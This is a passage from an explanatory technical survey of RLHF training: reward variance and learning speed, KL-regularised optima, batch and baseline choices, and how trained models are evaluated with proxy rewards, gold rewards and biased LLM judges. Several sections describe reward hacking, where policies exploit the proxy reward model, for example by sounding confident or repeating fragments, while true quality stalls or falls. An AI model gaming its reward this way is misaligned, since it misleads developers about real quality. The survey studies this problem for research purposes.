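CoRPO did slightly worse on the task it trained on and slightly better on the other one. This fits the idea that a higher baseline reduces overfitting, but the gains on the other task are only 1.5 and 0.2 points. The GRPO run on coding also showed a sign of commitment. The share of hard coding problems that GRPO judged correctly at least once in 16 attempts fell from 87.0% midway through training to 81.7% at the end, while CoRPO's share rose from 75.6% to 80.9%.

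This floor would be hard to use with a reward model trained on human comparisons, because no fixed score separates acceptable responses from bad ones. Even the best response could get a negative advantage on a prompt whose scores have a low offset, and the floor would never apply to a prompt whose scores have a high offset.

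## What decides how fast the reward rises?

The reward rises quickly when the reward model gives clearly different scores to the responses the policy is likely to write, and slowly when those scores are nearly equal. Baselines, batch size and learning rate also affect the speed, but they only help the trainer use these differences in score.

### What it means for a run to converge

People usually say that a run has converged when its reward curve flattens. The policy may still be changing, because probability can move between responses with similar scores with little effect on the average. A stricter meaning is that the policy has stopped changing. Even then the policy may be poor, because training can stall on a worse response, as it did in some of the bandit runs. The strictest meaning is that the policy has reached $\pi^*$, the optimum of the KL-regularised objective, which is the reference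 policy reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$.

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof that $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Fix a prompt $x$. Taking logarithms in the definition of $\pi^*$ gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Substituting this into the objective for any policy $\pi$ cancels the reference policy:

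$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. Any other policy falls short of it by $\beta$ times that policy's KL divergence from $\pi^*$. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), Kappen and Todorov found this result independently in control theory in 2005 and 2007, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

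Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, their scores are 1 and 0, and $\beta=0.1$. The optimal policy gives the higher-scoring response a probability of 99.995%. The objective starts at 0.5 and can rise to 0.931.

At the optimum, every response has the same KL-shaped reward, $\beta\log Z(x)$, so updates with a group baseline stop.

### Why runs stop well short of the optimum

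The optimum can depend on responses that the policy never samples. Suppose one response scores 3 points above all the others, and the reference policy gives it a probability of one in a billion. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimum multiplies its odds by $e^{30}$, about 10 trillion, giving it about 99.99% of the probability. A run of 600 steps with 512 responses each draws about 307,000 responses. Even if all of them were for this one prompt, the starting policy would have about a 0.03% chance of producing the response. Training is therefore unlikely to find it unless reinforcing similar responses first raises its probability.

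Developers also stop early, usually after a few passes through the prompts, because long training against a reward model can lower the true quality of the responses.

Some trainers do not aim at $\pi^*$ in the first place. GRPO adds an estimate of the KL divergence to the loss, and the usual estimate, called k3, is

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}-1+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

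This estimator's average is the correct divergence, but *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that its average gradient is that of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which has the two policies swapped. In the two-response example, this lowers the final probability of the better response from 99.995% to 95.2%. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation raises it to 99.8%. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) points out that this division weakens the penalty when the policy concentrates on one response. Putting the plain log-ratio into the loss is worse. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that its average gradient is zero, so it does not restrain the policy at all.

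### Reward variance limits the speed

For a given policy and prompt, the reward variance is the variance of the score over the policy's own responses:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

Reward variance is different from the variance of the gradient estimate, which hinders training and which a baseline reduces. The policy needs variance in the reward to learn. Razin, Wang and colleagues proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that low reward variance makes training slow however accurate the reward model is.

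With two responses and a single logit, the true gradient is $p(1-p)(r_A-r_B)$ and the reward variance is $p(1-p)(r_A-r_B)^2$. Both are small if the scores are close or if one response is very rare. A reward model that strongly prefers a response the policy almost never writes is therefore not much help.

The general argument uses the fact that the gradient is the covariance between the reward and $s=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so

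$$\|\nabla_\theta J\|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[R]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2}.$$

Razin and colleagues instead separated the responses whose reward lies within a distance $c$ of the mean from the rest. The responses near the mean contribute at most an amount proportional to $c$, and the others have a total probability of at most $\mathrm{Var}[R]/c^2$. Choosing the best $c$ gives a bound proportional to $\mathrm{Var}[R]^{1/3}$, which is looser than the covariance bound but supports the same conclusion.

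A small gradient at the start would not matter much if it grew quickly. They therefore also showed that the reward variance itself can grow only slowly when it is low. The resulting theorem concerns the time $t_\gamma$ that the expected reward needs to rise by $\gamma$:

$$t_\gamma\ \ge\ \frac{\min\{1-e^{-\gamma/9},\,1-e^{-7/(3\beta)}\}}{8L^2K^2}\cdot\frac{1}{V_0^{1/3}}.$$

$V_0$ is the reward variance of the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. $L$ is the maximum response length, and $K$ measures how much the model's logits can change when its weights change. If $V_0$ is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward used in training.

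The proof assumes exact gradients, infinitely small steps and rewards between −1 and 1. It also gives only a minimum time, so high variance does not guarantee fast progress. *MMR1* (2025) gives a partial converse for REINFORCE, in which the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to its reward variance, with a constant that depends on the model.

### When a less accurate reward model teaches better

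Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model can rank every response correctly and still give them all nearly the same score. Razin and colleagues compared such a model with one that gives a high score to a single good response and ranks almost all the other pairs wrongly. For a simplified policy with a separate logit for each response, they proved that training with the perfectly accurate model can be slower by any factor. The inaccurate model works because the one response it scores far above the rest is a good one.

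They tested this with Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Scores from ArmoRM, an existing reward model, stood in for human judgement and are called the gold reward. The score used in training is the proxy reward. They trained five reward models on pairs of responses labelled by the gold reward, varying how many of the pairs came from the policy. A sixth reward model used the gold reward but divided its scores by 1,000 on half the prompts, which preserved the ranking of responses to each prompt. They trained the policy with RLOO, using two responses per prompt and $\beta=0.05$.

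| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on the policy's responses | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

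They rescaled each reward so that its scores over 5,000 responses to 500 prompts had a variance of 1. Only about a quarter of the gold reward's variance (0.256) therefore came from differences between responses to the same prompt. The rest came from differences between prompts, which RLOO's baseline cancels.

Training on the shrunk gold reward raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. During the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy even worked better than training on the gold reward directly. This advantage was temporary, because the gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies. Policies trained on accurate rewards also drifted less, reaching the same gold reward at a lower KL divergence.

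The shrunk reward is an artificial case in which half of the prompts contributed almost nothing to RLOO's updates. GRPO would have restored most of the lost size by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The comparison with the unmodified gold reward is more relevant to practice.

Across the six reward models, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the rise in proxy reward after one epoch, and 0.83 with the rise in gold reward. Accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28 with the rise in gold reward. An average of reward variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with it, at 0.94. But six is a small sample, and in four variants with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the correlation between reward variance and the rise in gold reward was only 0.26 to 0.41.

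Part of the 0.98 correlation probably comes from the units. After the rescaling, two responses to the same prompt typically differ by more points under a high-variance reward model, so the same improvement looks larger. Units are not the whole explanation, because the correlation with the proxy was still 0.94 in a variant that instead scaled each reward by its average spread within prompts. But that scaling gives every reward model the same $V_0$, so the theorem cannot explain the remaining differences either.

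### The best reward model depends on the policy

The reward variance depends on which responses the policy tends to write. Four public reward models gave variances of 0.50 to 0.64 for a Llama 3.2 1B policy that Razin and colleagues had fine-tuned on UltraFeedback. For Meta's instruction-tuned version of the same model, the variances were 0.26 to 0.34, presumably because its responses to a prompt are more alike.

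The table shows how much the gold reward rose after two epochs with each reward model. The numbers in the headings are scores on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test. Each policy has its own reward scale, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Policy | GRM-Llama 3B (90.9) | GRM-Gemma 2B (88.4) | Tulu 8B (74.5) | RM-Gemma 2B (65.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
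| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The reward model with the top RewardBench score was best for four of the six policies, so benchmark accuracy is still a useful guide. But for the fine-tuned Llama 1B, the third-ranked reward model was clearly best. Some of the other gaps are no larger than the variation between runs.

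High reward variance alone does not guarantee the largest rise in gold reward. RM-Gemma 2B had the highest variance for every policy and always produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but never in gold reward. It correctly ranked only 64% to 68% of the policies' own response pairs, compared with 70% to 76% for the other three reward models.

### Groups with equal rewards

Variance is lowest when every response in a group has the same reward. Every advantage is then zero under both RLOO and GRPO, so the policy learns nothing from the group. Using a batch-wide mean as the baseline would add only noise, because it gives every response in the group the same advantage.

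Exact ties are common with checkable answers. If the policy solves a problem 90% of the time, four responses have a 66% chance of all getting the same reward, and sixteen have a 19% chance. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) found that leaving tied groups out of the batch average raised the final pass rate on mathematics problems. Permanently dropping a problem once the policy solved it in at least 90% of attempts also helped.

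A reward model rarely gives two different texts exactly the same score, so groups of responses are more often nearly tied than exactly tied. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which enlarges the updates from nearly tied groups but adds no information about which response is better. If the KL penalty is part of the reward, even a group with equal scores gets nonzero advantages, which only pull the policy back towards the reference policy.

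### Learning rate and batch size

A standard bound from optimisation theory shows how these two settings interact. Let $g$ be the true gradient, $V$ the variance of the estimate from one response, $N$ the number of responses and $H$ a limit on the curvature of the objective. A step of size $\alpha$ improves the objective on average by at least

$$\alpha\|g\|^2-\frac{H\alpha^2}{2}\Big(\|g\|^2+\frac{V}{N}\Big),$$

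and the step that maximises this bound is

$$\alpha=\frac1H\cdot\frac{\|g\|^2}{\|g\|^2+V/N}.$$

In the earlier two-response example with the expected reward as baseline, $\|g\|^2$ is 0.0081 and $V$ is 0.0576. The best step is 12% of its maximum with one response in the batch, 50% with seven and 90% with 64. A larger batch therefore allows a higher learning rate until noise is no longer the main limit. *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* uses a related bound to adjust the learning rate during training according to how reliable the gradient is.

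The formula also suggests why multiplying all rewards by a constant does not solve the problem of low variance. The constant enlarges the noise as much as the gradient. Razin and colleagues tried this and saw no change in their results. They used a learning rate of 1e-7 and reported that much higher rates made training unstable and much lower ones made it extremely slow.

Khatri and colleagues measured the effect of batch size when training on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Small batches looked better at first, but larger ones overtook them and reached a higher pass rate. With small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving while the pass rate on held-out problems from the training set was still rising.

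### Responses per prompt

Hou, Du and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model with PPO against a learned reward model in *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), using 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 responses per prompt. The prompts covered chat, mathematics and programming. The training reward rose faster with more responses per prompt, and most of the improvement on benchmarks came between one and four responses. The score on a test of general preferences dropped significantly with sixteen responses.

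The batch grew in proportion to the number of responses per prompt, so the run with sixteen responses trained on sixteen times as much text per update as the run with one. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the larger batch could explain the faster rise. To separate the two effects, Khatri and colleagues kept the total batch fixed while varying the number of responses per prompt from 8 to 32, and the reward curves barely changed. The two experiments suggest that the total number of responses matters more than how they are divided among prompts, at least with eight or more per prompt. However, the second result comes from tasks with checkable answers and might not hold when a reward model scores the responses.

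Khatri and colleagues also compared dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the batch's, and not dividing at all. All three performed similarly, which suggests that the dispute over GRPO's divisor matters little for this kind of task.

### The KL coefficient

The coefficient $\beta$ has no effect on the first update, because the policy still equals the reference policy and the log-ratio is zero for every response. The penalty starts to slow training as the policy moves away from the reference. In the example with scores of 1 and 0 and equal starting probabilities, the gap between the KL-shaped rewards begins at 1. By the time the better response is 20 times as likely as the other, the gap has fallen to 0.70 with $\beta=0.1$ and to 0.85 with $\beta=0.05$. With $\beta=1$, the gap reaches zero once the better response is 2.7 times as likely.

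At ordinary values of $\beta$, the penalty probably isn't the main reason reward curves flatten early. Razin and colleagues found that a very high $\beta$ made progress extremely slow, but moderate changes did not noticeably affect their comparisons.

### Can early training predict the rest of the curve?

For checkable answers, it sometimes can. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on training runs and described the curves with

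$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_C$ is the average reward after an amount of compute $C$, and $R_0$ is the starting value. $A$ is the level the curve approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets the steepness. With $B=2$, a run has made 10% of its total gain at a third of $C_{\text{mid}}$, 90% at three times $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 99% at ten times.

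In their largest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training an 8-billion-parameter model and extrapolated it to 100,000. The later measurements closely followed the prediction. Extrapolating from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours gave a similar result for a larger model. The fits left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, and they estimated the uncertainty in $A$ at about 0.02 from three repeated runs. Predictions worked for stable training recipes. Some methods that led early on had lower final levels.

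*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026) compared this S-shaped curve with a straight line in the logarithm of compute. Both matched the data well over the fitted range and diverged only beyond it. Which one predicted better varied between runs and benchmarks. A good fit to early training therefore does not show that $A$ is a real ceiling.

The reward in Khatri and colleagues' runs was the share of mathematics problems solved, and they used no KL penalty. That share cannot exceed 1 and directly measures the ability they wanted to improve, whereas a reward model's score has no natural maximum and is only a proxy. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, the training reward kept rising late in the run while benchmark scores hardly improved, so even a correct forecast of the reward curve would have overstated the later progress.

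## How is the trained model's performance measured?

The most direct way to test a trained model is to ask people which responses they prefer. This is slow and expensive, so most papers report substitutes. Ahmadian and colleagues used two on the same 1,000 test prompts. The first was the average score from the training reward model, which they called intrinsic because training maximises it. The second was the win rate with GPT-4 as the judge, which they called extrinsic because it stands in for human preference.

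### Proxy reward

The proxy reward takes little compute to measure on held-out prompts, and it shows which of several methods trained against the same reward model optimised the score best.

A high reward model score on held-out prompts shows only that the policy has not memorised responses to the training prompts. It does not show whether the responses are good, because the policy learned to write whatever raises that score. If the reward model overrates answers that sound confident, for example, the policy learns to sound confident, and its answers to new prompts get high scores too.

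Even random errors in the reward model make the proxy reward too optimistic. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, write the proxy score as $\hat X=X+Z$, where $X$ is the true quality of a response and $Z$ is independent noise. If both are normally distributed and the noise averages zero, the expected quality of a response with proxy score $\hat x$ is

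$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid\hat X=\hat x]=\mathbb{E}[X]+\big(\hat x-\mathbb{E}[X]\big)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the noise has half the variance of the true quality, responses that score 3 points above average are only 2 points better than average, because selecting for high scores also selects for responses whose scores are too high. In this simple model, quality still rises whenever the proxy score rises, but in real training quality can eventually fall while the proxy score keeps rising.

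*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared many training methods on a model with 2 billion weights. Some policies collapsed into repeating identical outputs and still earned high rewards. One of the paper's examples of bad output is a summary that repeats the fragment "increa" over and over.

### Gold reward

The gold reward is the score from a stronger judge that training does not use. Gao and colleagues replaced human judges entirely with a gold model, InstructGPT's reward model with 6 billion weights. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then trained policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. Because the gold model's score is the standard for quality in this setting, they could measure the gap between proxy and gold scores at any point without paying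 for human labels.

The gold model is itself a network trained on human comparisons, and it had the same architecture as the proxies, so they may have shared some of its errors. If both overrate long responses, padding raises both scores, and the gap between them does not reveal the problem. The gold model's labels were also more consistent than human ones, because it always preferred the response it scored higher, while people often contradict each other. Gold reward is therefore good evidence of how policies exploit a proxy, but weaker evidence that people would like the result.

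### KL divergence and the reward-against-KL curve

A reward score does not show how far the policy moved to get it, so researchers often plot reward against the KL divergence from the reference policy. This plot is useful for comparing runs of the same method. If two runs reach the same gold reward at 10 and 20 nats, the first did so with less drift. The plot also makes runs with different learning rates easier to compare, since a run with a higher rate reaches a given divergence in fewer steps.

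The divergence measures how much the policy has changed, not whether it has improved, so a large divergence can reflect a trivial change and a small one a serious change. If the policy learns to open every response with a phrase that the reference policy used 1% of the time, that alone adds $\ln 100=4.6$ nats, though the responses may be no better or worse. If the policy gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time instead of 0.01%, and nothing else changes, the divergence is only 0.036 nats.

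The KL divergence needed for a given improvement also depends on the optimization method. Gao and colleagues compared PPO with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. They calculated the KL divergence of best-of-$n$ from the starting policy as $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, which is 1.8 nats for $n=16$ and 5.9 nats for $n=1{,}000$. PPO needed far more nats for the same improvement. Best-of-$n$ only selects among samples from the starting policy, while each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy that the previous step produced, so the drift accumulates. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

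A lower KL divergence does not prove that one method exploited the reward model less than another. Comparisons at equal KL are more reasonable for similar methods such as GRPO and REINFORCE++, although even these two apply the KL penalty differently.

### Win rate

A win rate is easier to interpret than a reward because it does not depend on a reward model's scale, but it varies with what the trained model is compared against. Ahmadian and colleagues compared their trained model's summaries with reference summaries from the dataset, and its dialogue responses with the ones people had preferred. Spangher and colleagues compared their trained model with the model before reinforcement learning. A 70% win rate in one of these tests is therefore not comparable with 70% in another.

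A win rate also doesn't measure how much better the winning response is. A model that is slightly better than its opponent on every prompt could win 100% of comparisons, while a model that is much better on 60% of prompts and slightly worse on the rest would win 60%.

The choice of judge also affects the measured gap between methods. When Spangher and colleagues replaced a judge of 2 billion weights with one of 7 billion, GRPO's win rate on Reddit summaries rose from 65% to 75%, while the win rate of REINFORCE with a baseline rose only from 66% to 69%.

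### Sampling error

For a win rate $p$ on $n$ independent prompts, the 95% interval is approximately

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A 70% win rate has a 95% confidence interval of ±2.8 points when measured on 1,000 prompts and ±6.4 points on 200. Narrowing it to ±1 point would take about 8,000 prompts.

The difference between two win rates is less certain than either one. In the earlier comparison on Reddit summaries, RLOO with two responses won 74.2% and REINFORCE with a moving average won 70.7%. If these figures came from independent samples of 1,000 prompts, the difference of 3.5 points would have an interval of ±3.9 points, so it could be due to chance. But both models answered the same prompts, so their results are probably correlated. If the judge's verdicts on the two models differed on only 20% of prompts, the interval would shrink to ±2.8 points and exclude zero. The win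 rates alone do not show how often the verdicts differed.

Spangher and colleagues chose 200 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, but a model has to win about 60% of comparisons for the chance to be that high. If a model wins 55%, the test would miss the difference about 70% of the time.

### What judge errors do to a win rate

Spangher and colleagues also estimated that their judge was right only 70% of the time. To see the effect, let $\theta$ be the true win rate, $q_1$ the chance that the judge picks the trained model's response when it is better, and $q_0$ the chance that the judge rejects it when it is worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the expected win rate as

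$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

If $q_1$ and $q_0$ are both 0.7, a true win rate of 80% appears as $0.8\times0.7+0.2\times0.3=62\%$. Using more prompts does not correct this error, because the estimate converges to 62%.

Symmetric errors like these move every measured win rate towards 50%. A real gap of 5 points between two methods appears as 2 points, and detecting it takes about six times as many prompts. In the test with 200 prompts, a model would need a true win rate of 75% to have a measured win rate of 60%.

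Symmetric errors keep the methods in the right order on average, but uneven errors can change the order. Suppose the judge favours long answers and the trained model writes longer ones than its opponent. If the judge correctly labels 85% of the model's true wins but only 65% of its true losses, a model that truly wins half its comparisons appears to win $0.5\times0.85+0.5\times0.35=60\%$ of them.

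*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) reverses the formula to recover the true win rate:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

This turns 62% back into 80%. But estimating $q_0$ and $q_1$ requires human labels for some prompts, and dividing by 0.4 makes the interval 2.5 times as wide even if $q_0$ and $q_1$ are known exactly. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tested the correction on real comparisons, with human labels for 10% of the data. The 90% intervals were on average 76 to 96 points wide, nearly useless for a number between 0 and 100. Prediction-powered inference, which adjusts the judge's win rate by its average error on the labelled prompts, gave intervals of 35 to 44 points, and refined versions gave narrower ones.

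Current judges are usually right more than 70% of the time. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (*Reliability without Validity*, 2026) tested 21 of them, including the leading models of April 2026, on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations with expert human verdicts. Excluding comparisons that the experts called ties, the judges agreed with the experts 79% to 85% of the time. If a judge is right 85% of the time, a true win rate of 80% appears as 71%.

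Norman and colleagues warn that some of this agreement is due to chance. They also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, and got only 0.38 to 0.51. The gap between the two measures probably overstates the role of chance, because the kappa figures seem to include ties that the agreement figures leave out. If there were no ties and the two labels were equally common, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

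An LLM judge's verdict can also depend on the order in which it sees two summaries. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of news summaries of similar length to four LLM judges in both orders. When the judges had to choose a winner, they picked the summary in the same position both times, and so reversed their verdict, on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Letting the judges declare a tie and adding a reflection step together cut the disagreement between orders by 44% to 65%.

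### Do judges prefer longer answers?

Length bias matters especially for RLHF because training often makes responses longer. A reward model can learn from human comparisons to favor long answers. If the judge has the same bias, it counts the added length as an improvement.

In the experiment by Zarei and colleagues, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. When they held every summary to about 10% of its article's length, the longer one won 57%. The original preference for longer summaries may not have been all bias, because a longer summary can include more of what matters.

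In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) separated length from content by padding answers to about 2.8 times their original length without adding anything useful. The bias score is the share of verdicts favoring the longer answer minus the share favoring the shorter one.

| Judge | Length bias | Markdown bias |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
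| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The length test had only 50 pairs, so the two negative scores could be due to chance. The preference for markdown (headings, bold text and lists) was mostly larger than the preference for length. In a small check on 30 pairs, two people chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

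Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias. In all 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. They used only one set of judging instructions, and others might give different results. A correlation so close to zero is surprising, because longer answers are often more complete and a good judge should sometimes prefer them for that reason. Judging from these studies, length bias probably varies with the judge, the instructions and the task, so researchers need to check it for the judge they use.

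### Correcting for length

Researchers can hold responses to a fixed length, as Zarei and colleagues did, or correct the results statistically. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe a correction for human votes. Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The ranking gives each model a strength $\beta$, and the correction adds a term for length:

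$$P(\text{A beats B})=\sigma\big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma z\big),\qquad z=\frac{\ell_A-\ell_B}{\ell_A+\ell_B}.$$

Here $\ell$ is an answer's length in tokens, and $\gamma$ is the effect of length. The regression estimates $\gamma$ from all the votes. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens have $z=0.02$, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens have $z=0.33$, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. The strengths then compare the models as if their answers were equally long. The full correction has similar terms for markdown. Length had the largest effect, and the correction moved GPT-4o mini down the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet up. AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with a language-model judge, uses a similar method for its length-controlled win rate.

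Correcting for length can also remove real differences in quality. If a model writes longer answers because it explains its reasoning, and the explanations make the answers better, the regression may attribute part of that improvement to length. Li and colleagues acknowledge that observational data cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of quality.

### The Nemotron case

In 2024 NVIDIA trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct using REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline, and called the new model Nemotron. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports the model's results.

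| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 8.22 | 8.98 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 38.1% | 57.6% |
| Arena Hard, win rate | 55.7% | 85.0% |
| Mean response length, characters | 1,729 | 2,200 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 82.2% | 82.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 91.6% | 90.9% |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 80.5% | 83.5% |

The three judged scores rose sharply while responses grew by 27%. Scores on the tests with checkable answers barely changed, and the coding gain was about five problems out of 164. Wang and colleagues argue that the high length-controlled score suggests the extra text is meaningful. This is somewhat persuasive, because 19.5 points is a large gain on a measure that already adjusts for length. But that measure does not correct for markdown, which many judges also favour.

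Wang and colleagues caution that the judge on all three benchmarks, a version of GPT-4 Turbo in each case, might have been unable to judge the best responses properly. People generally considered GPT-4 Turbo weaker than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the models in the comparison. Wang and colleagues had also used MT-Bench to choose the checkpoint, which can inflate its score on that benchmark.

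NVIDIA's *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct* model card lists the model as first on all three automatic benchmarks on 1 October 2024. On 24 October, it ranked 9th on Chatbot Arena, which uses human votes, and 26th after the correction for style. People evidently liked its answers, but length and formatting accounted for a good part of its rank. Without the starting model's corrected rank, these figures do not show how much training improved the substance of its answers.

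### Human preference

The other measures are meant to predict human preference, which is itself noisy. For NVIDIA's dataset, three to five people compared each pair of responses on a scale from "much better" to "much worse". Their raw ratings agreed only moderately, with a weighted kappa of 0.49, so a judge that disagrees with one person may agree with another. The kappa rose to 0.88 after the researchers removed outlying ratings and pairs without a clear winner.

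The result also depends on who compares the responses and what instructions they get. NVIDIA told its annotators to prioritize instruction-following and correctness, and to choose the shorter answer if everything else was equal. Chatbot Arena's visitors write their own prompts and judge the responses by their own criteria.

Some properties of a model do not show up when people compare responses. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B with RLOO and other methods on preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They then gave the model messages in African American English and Standard American English and measured which personality traits it associated with the writer. The model associated very good and very bad traits with African American English and neutral ones with Standard American English, and training left this pattern largely unchanged.

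### Response length, diversity and perplexity

Simple statistics of the text can reveal problems that don't show up in a single score. Perplexity measures how well the policy predicts the preferred responses in the test set. A perplexity of 30 means that the policy is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. Diversity is the share of words, or short word sequences, in the policy's output that are distinct. Ahmadian and colleagues report both measures for Llama 7B on assistant dialogues.

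| Method | Length in tokens | Perplexity | Diversity of single words |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses | 60.6 | 27.6 | 0.10 |
| REINFORCE, moving average | 47.2 | 27.2 | 0.13 |
| PPO | 16.5 | 40.4 | 0.34 |
| DPO | 104.4 | 33.8 | 0.08 |

PPO has the highest diversity, but its responses are so short that they have little room to repeat words. Diversity scores are comparable only between texts of similar length. Perplexity measures how well the policy predicts other people's text, so a policy that settles on one good style can get a worse perplexity even if its own responses are excellent.

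### Variation between training runs

A confidence interval over prompts treats the trained model as fixed. Training it again with a different random seed would produce a different model and a different score. *Contextual Candour* (2026) lists the order of the data, the initial values of any added weights and the sampling of responses as sources of this variation. It reports leak rates of 4.55, 6.28 and 7.31 over three seeds for a model of 14 billion weights trained with GRPO to withhold sensitive information.

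Most of the other recent figures on variation between runs come from tasks with checkable answers. In *MLToolBench* (2026), three runs of the same method solved 46.8%, 48.0% and 48.8% of tasks. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models on programming problems and found a standard deviation below 0.5 points for a model with 32 billion weights and 0.7 to 1.0 points for one with 7 billion. The variation can also depend on the starting model. *PRIOR* (2026) used the same GRPO settings on two versions of one model and found standard deviations of 0.19 and 1.08 points. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 35 billion weights and found that the variation between seeds was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe.

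If the standard deviation between seeds is 1 point, the interval for a 70% win rate on 1,000 prompts grows from ±2.8 to ±3.5 points. A comparison of two methods with one run each has an uncertainty of ±2.8 points from the seeds alone, and adding prompts does not reduce it.

Averaging over three seeds helps, but three runs give only a rough idea of how much scores vary between runs. If scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the measured one. Repeating only the policy training also leaves out variation in the reward model, which would make somewhat different errors if the developers retrained it.

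## How long should training run?

Training should stop before the gold reward, a score from a judge that training does not use, starts to fall. The gold reward can peak while the proxy reward is still rising, and researchers call the stage after the peak overoptimisation. No formula reliably predicts the right number of steps, so developers have to check quality during the run. A better reward model and some changes to the training method can delay the peak.

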